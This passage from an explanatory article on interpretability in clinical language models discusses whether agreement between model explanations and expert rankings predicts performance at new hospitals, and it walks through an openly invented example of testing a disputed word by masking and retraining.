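Holding the original score constant adds one model to each figure. Using Spearman correlations raises the basic figures to about 31 and 90. Measurement noise has a larger effect. If the reliability is 0.67 for agreement and 0.9 for performance at the new hospital, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.39, and the study needs about 50 models. The formula also assumes that the models are independent, so three near-identical copies of each of ten models do not count as 30 models.

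Even a real correlation might be only modestly useful. If expert agreement and performance on new data are both normally distributed and their correlation is 0.5, the model with higher agreement also performs better in 67% of random pairs of models. With a correlation of 0.3, this falls to 60%.

Some existing results come close to this design. Resck and colleagues report in an appendix that performance on new data rose with plausibility across versions of the language model DistilBERT. Those versions differed in how strongly training favoured human rationales, so the extra training signal could have improved both performance and plausibility. Ferreira and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing random seeds, and found no such relation.

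Research on images has covered more models. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares heatmaps from more than 100 vision networks with human attention, dividing each Spearman correlation by the agreement among people. It recommends considering alignment with human attention to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. Testing that advice would require checking whether models with higher agreement scores are more accurate on new data, holding original accuracy constant.

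### From a disputed word to a verdict

Until a study of this kind supports choosing between models by their agreement with experts, developers can use disagreements to choose which words or rules to test, then judge from the results whether the model is at fault.

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) shows why the second step matters. The researchers trained BioClinicalBERT to predict from notes whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. SHAP scores showed that the model relied heavily on words such as "discharge", "dc" and "tomorrow", so the researchers masked suspect words in the training notes and retrained it. Its probabilities became more accurate, but its AUROC did not consistently improve and it caught fewer next-day discharges.

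That result cannot show whether the model was wrong to rely on the words. The test notes came from the same hospital and still contained them, so ignoring them could lower the score even if relying on them would fail elsewhere. The words may also record a doctor's legitimate plan. In one example, the masking removed "tomorrow" but left "Likely home", which still reveals much of the plan.

The disagreement over the word "increase" in the readmission study could be tested through to a conclusion. XGBoost ranked the word far higher than clinicians did, perhaps because it appears in medication instructions and so indicates that the patient did not die in hospital. Before running any test, the developer writes down this explanation and the results that would count against it. The numbers below are invented to show the reasoning.

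1. **Does the model rely on the word?** The developer removes every copy of "increase", "increased" and "increasing" from 500 notes. As a control, they remove an equally common word from the same parts of the notes. Patients who died cannot be readmitted, so if the word marks survival, removing it should lower the predicted risk. If the risk falls by 1.5 points for "increase" and 0.2 for the control, the model relies on the word in the way the explanation predicts. A clear rise would count against the explanation. If both figures were 0.2, the high rank would probably be noise and the case would end here.
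2. **Does it only mark survival?** The developer retrains the model on patients who left hospital alive and repeats the edit. If the effect disappears, the remedy is to exclude patients who died, and the word can stay. Suppose that the risk still falls by 1.2 points.
3. **Does the word help elsewhere?** The developer trains another model with the word masked and tests both models on the same patients at a second hospital, masking the word there too for the second model. If the AUROC is 0.628 with the word and 0.640 without it, and the 95% interval for the gain is 0.004 to 0.020, the word did harm there and should go. If the masked model did worse, the word was useful and the clinicians had underrated it.

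If the interval includes both a useful gain and a real loss, the result is inconclusive until more patients are available. Testing many words also produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level will wrongly flag an average of one in 20 harmless words, so researchers should retest any flagged word on new patients.

The developer can also check whether the clinicians' ranking was worth collecting by running the same tests on the 20 most disputed words and 20 randomly chosen ones. If six disputed words and one random word prove harmful, disagreement is a good guide to which words to test. If the two groups fail equally often, the developer could choose words at random and save the clinicians' time.
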